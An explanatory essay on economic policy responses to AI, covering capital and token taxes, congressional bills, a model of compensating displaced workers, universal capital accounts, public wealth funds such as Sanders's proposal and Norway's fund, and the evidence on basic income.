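An obvious response is to tax capital more. The United States taxes a capital gain, the rise in an asset's value, only when the owner sells, and usually at a lower rate than wages. If the owner dies first, nobody pays income tax on that gain. For example, if a founder's shares cost her almost nothing and are worth $100 million when she dies, her children can inherit them and sell them at that price without owing capital gains tax.

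Dynan and colleagues cite the legal scholar Zachary Liscow, who wants to end that rule and restore earlier, higher tax rates on top incomes and company profits. In its April policy paper, quoted in Fortune (2026), OpenAI suggests higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", on corporate income or on "sustained AI-driven returns". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory". OpenAI would not pay a tax on profits until it made a profit, though its shareholders would pay more under a higher capital gains tax. Amodei also mentions taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax as ways to fund long-term income support.

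The main objection to taxing AI profits is that people save and invest less when they keep less of the return. Amodei answers that AI may make growth so fast that sharing it becomes the harder problem. Another answer is that some profits are larger than investors need to make investing worthwhile. Suppose an investor would build a data centre for a return of 8% and gets 20%. A tax that takes half of the extra 12 points leaves her with 14%, so she still builds. In practice, a tax authority can't easily tell that she needed only 8%.

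Neither answer solves the problem that capital can move. A company can assign its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, so a single country that raises its rates gets less revenue and loses more investment than it would if others did the same. Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to rely more on consumption taxes, which owners pay when they spend their gains. The United States is the only one of the 38 OECD countries without a value-added tax, the usual way to tax consumption. Poorer households spend nearly all their income, so such a tax would hit them hardest unless Congress exempted a moderate amount of spending or gave the money back.

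### Taxing the use of AI

A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one. AI companies charge many customers by the number of tokens their models read and write, and a token tax adds a percentage to that bill. The tax can raise money even from companies that have no profits to tax. Irwin and colleagues also think it is easier to enforce than most taxes on automation, because the cloud companies that run the models could check how many tokens customers use.

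Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a bill that he and two other House Democrats introduced in August. The bill would tax large AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell or their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. A firm that runs an open-weight model to cut its staff costs would pay the tax itself. The tax would fund new jobs in house-building, infrastructure, child care and elder care, and its rate would rise if unemployment rose.

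Other proposals in Congress would tax the energy that data centres use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly has proposed taxing technology companies to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund" that would deal with job losses, as Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

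The most common objection to a tax on AI use is that it discourages good uses along with bad ones, raising the price of a pupil's AI tutor as well as that of software that replaces a clerk. Irwin and colleagues reply that the tax should apply only to final consumers and exempt AI that businesses buy to make something else. That would protect investment, but a company that replaced its call centre with a chatbot would pay no tax on the chatbot. Casar wants to tax such companies because he thinks the tax system already rewards firms for automating.

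He has a point about the tax system, which taxes labor more heavily than equipment. Payroll taxes add roughly 15% to the cost of employing someone, while the Congressional Budget Office puts the tax rate on ordinary new equipment at around 6%. Congress could narrow the gap by cutting payroll taxes rather than making AI more expensive. Dynan and colleagues warn that this would weaken the idea that people earn their pensions through work, an idea that has helped protect Social Security politically.

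AI use is also hard to measure. The same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another, or in one company's system than in another's. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids most of this problem, but a company that includes AI in a $30 office subscription could claim that the AI part was worth $1.

Korinek and Lockwood think a token tax suits an economy in which people are still the main consumers. They would tax computing power and hardware instead if AI systems became large consumers themselves, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025). Anthropic adds that such taxes deserve serious study even though they would reduce its revenue.

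### When taxes can leave every group better off

Jackson and Kanik ask how high taxes must be for everyone to gain from AI. In their model, engineers build AI, doctors and teachers use it, and replaceable workers compete with it. Total output grows during the transition, so there is always enough to compensate the workers who lose. Engineers gain the most, and the tax they must pay depends on the policy's goal.

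The table applies the model's formulas to three equally sized groups with equal starting pay, assuming that building AI takes mostly engineers. One tax restores replaceable workers' pre-AI income, and the other gives all three groups the same percentage gain.

| Engineers' pay compared with replaceable workers' | Growth in output | Tax on engineers to restore old incomes | Tax on engineers to share gains equally |
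|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4% | 22% | 25% |
| 3 times | 10% | 27% | 33% |
| 5 times | 22% | 29% | 40% |
| 10 times | 45% | 28% | 45% |

A government that promises only to restore old incomes, so that nobody is worse off, needs a tax that rises and then falls, because engineers eventually earn so much that a smaller share of their pay is enough. If it promises everyone an equal gain, the tax has to keep rising, because the pay gap keeps widening.

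If a single company controls AI, taxing its profits does not at first raise enough to compensate replaceable workers, because their losses grow faster than the profits. The government therefore also has to tax engineers. Later, the profits can cover all of the compensation. Jackson and Kanik also find that engineers keep more after tax if the government caps the monopolist's price or taxes away all its profit than if it leaves the monopoly in place and taxes only part of the profit.

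These results assume that people work just as much however heavily they are taxed, but engineers who paid an extra 45% in tax might work less or leave the country. The model also assumes that taxes on pay do no harm while taxes on products can reduce output, so it can't settle whether a token tax would be better than a tax on pay. Nobody earns income from capital in the model's competitive version, so it offers no guidance on taxing the owners who take everything in the "capital wins" scenario.

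### Capital accounts

Governments could also make more people owners of capital by opening universal capital accounts, which are investment accounts for everyone in some group, such as every newborn. Amodei mentions these accounts alongside basic income, and Anthropic's framework includes them even at its lowest level of unemployment.

A deposit of $5,000 at birth that earned 5% a year after inflation would be worth about $12,000 when the child turned 18 and about $119,000 when she turned 65. Deposits for the roughly 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year would cost $18 billion a year. But the accounts would not help people who are already adults, such as a clerk who loses her job at 52. Giving $5,000 to each of the roughly 270 million U.S. adults would cost $1.35 trillion, and withdrawing 4% a year would pay each of them only $200 a year.

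People can also end up with less in their accounts if they sell at a bad time or choose poor investments. The government could forbid them to sell, but Dynan and colleagues think people might then not feel they owned anything. A compromise would be to offer a few simple funds and penalise early withdrawals.

An account that tracks the stock market would also miss private companies, where much of the wealth from AI has been. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

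### A public wealth fund

A government can hold the shares in one fund and pay everyone from the returns, instead of opening millions of accounts. Paying $1,000 a year to 270 million adults costs $270 billion a year. If the fund pays out 4% of its value each year, it needs to be worth $6.75 trillion.

Sam Altman has suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to an American fund, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) put OpenAI's value at $850 billion in June. At that value, a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion and pay each adult about $6 a year. For 5% stakes to pay each adult $1,000 a year, the companies would have to be worth $135 trillion in total, roughly the value of all the world's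 listed companies.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger stake. His bill, described in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales give half of their shares to a sovereign wealth fund. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them so that the tax applied only to AI. Sanders estimates that the fund would initially pay about $1,000 a person. At the bill's 5% payout rate, paying that to about 340 million people would require AI businesses worth a total of about $13.6 trillion, 16 times OpenAI's value in June.

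The fund would also struggle to raise cash for the payments, because it couldn't sell its shares and would have to rely on dividends. Large American companies usually pay out less than 2% of their value a year in dividends, and Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies aren't profitable. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, has warned that the companies or their shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

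Some of the disagreement is about control. Sanders wants the fund's voting shares to let the public block decisions that would cause widespread job losses. But people who receive a yearly cheque from the fund would have a reason to want those decisions, since cutting staff can raise profits. A government that relied on dividends from an AI company might also hesitate to switch off that company's models. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) raises the concern that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own weak profits.

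A fund that held shares in thousands of companies and didn't try to run them would avoid much of this. People's Policy Project's *Social Wealth Fund for America* proposes that the government gradually buy stocks, bonds and property, and give every American one share in the fund, with no right to sell it. The government might have to borrow to do this. If it borrowed $1 trillion at 4% and bought shares that returned 7% on average, it would make $30 billion a year, or about $110 an adult. But a 30% fall in the market would cost it $300 billion. Share prices already reflect the profits investors expect from AI, so the fund would do unusually well only if AI turned out to be more profitable than they expect.

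The closest real example is Norway, which has saved its oil revenue in a fund worth around $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 per inhabitant. The fund invests only abroad, and the government aims to spend about 3% of it a year through the ordinary budget instead of sending people cheques. The state built the fund over three decades from oil it already controlled, but AI companies belong to private shareholders, so the United States would have to buy stakes in them, tax them or persuade them to give shares away.

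A tax on profits works a little like ownership, because it gives the government a share of what companies earn. Dynan and colleagues suggest that company shares would be harder for a later Congress to give up than a tax. They would also be harder to avoid, because companies avoid tax to leave more money for their shareholders, and the government would be one. Dynan and colleagues think the government could start buying modest amounts of shares now, or pass a law that starts the purchases automatically if capital's share of income passes a set level. Waiting for certainty could make this harder, because the people who gain most from AI would have more political power by then.

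### Basic income

A dividend of $1,000 a year would help many households but wouldn't replace a wage. Proposals for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, often aim to cover basic living costs. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each person $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for someone living alone, would cost more than $5 trillion a year. That is nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defence and interest.

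The net cost would be lower, because many people would pay the money back in tax. Americans' personal income is about $26 trillion, so an extra 20% tax on all of it would roughly cover the cost. A single person earning $75,000 would pay $15,000 and receive $15,000. But everyone would lose 20 cents of each extra dollar they earned, on top of current taxes. Using basic income to replace existing benefits would be cheaper, but poor families would probably lose out. The economists Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein found that this change would shift money towards middle-income households and people without children or disabilities.

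Alaska has paid all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. IPPR's *A citizen's income and wealth fund for the UK* explains that the only major condition is having lived in the state for a full calendar year. The amount varies with the fund's returns and was $1,312 in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend didn't reduce employment overall, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason is that residents spend the money locally, which creates jobs.

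Larger payments seem to reduce work somewhat. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues published the first results in 2024. The larger payments lowered labour force participation by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients' other income was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's, but with the payments they were still almost $10,000 a year better off.

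Neither case is a good guide to a permanent $15,000 for everyone. Alaska's payment is too small to live on, and few people would give up a career for a payment that ends in three years. Dynan and colleagues add that if AI left too few jobs for everyone, governments might not mind much if some people worked less.

People may mind losing work even if they keep an income. In a survey of 12,000 Americans, 67% thought a future in which most people had no traditional job would be mostly bad. Asked how to provide for people in such a future, 39% chose a public job for anyone who wanted one and 31% chose a monthly payment. In an experiment in a refugee camp, work improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to work for a time without pay.

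Creating public jobs in construction would be harder now than in the 1930s, when government programmes employed millions of people, because the work needs more skills and machinery. Dynan and colleagues think care for children and older people would be more suitable, since some of it needs little training and many families can't afford enough of it. Casar's bill would spend part of its tax revenue this way.

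### Countries that use AI but host no AI companies

A government can't take a share of OpenAI's profits if OpenAI pays its taxes elsewhere. Irwin and colleagues favour token taxes partly because a country can collect them where people use the AI, even if the company and its computers are abroad. Many countries already charge value-added tax on foreign digital services in the same way.

Suppose a country of 50 million people spends $2 billion a year on foreign AI. A 10% token tax would raise $200 million, or $4 a person. If AI also put 100,000 call-centre workers earning $6,000 a year out of work, they would lose $600 million a year in pay, and the government would lose $120 million in revenue at a tax rate of 20%. The token tax would more than replace the lost revenue but only a third of the lost pay. Irwin and colleagues would exempt businesses, which probably account for most of the spending,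 so their version would raise far less. And if AI companies added the tax to their prices, customers in the country would pay it instead of shareholders in California.

Countries that tax AI may also face pressure from the United States. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues list a veto by the leading AI powers among the objections to token taxes. A country that taxed domestic and foreign AI at the same rate would be harder to accuse of discrimination, but if it had no AI companies of its own, the tax would still fall mainly on foreign ones.

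A country can also own shares in AI companies without hosting any. Common Wealth's *Canada's Sovereign Wealth Fund* proposes a fund that would invest around the world and pay part of its returns to every Canadian. This suits countries that have savings or can borrow cheaply. A poor country that borrows at 10% to buy shares that return 7% would lose money, so it would need grants or a share of richer countries' tax revenue to benefit in the same way.
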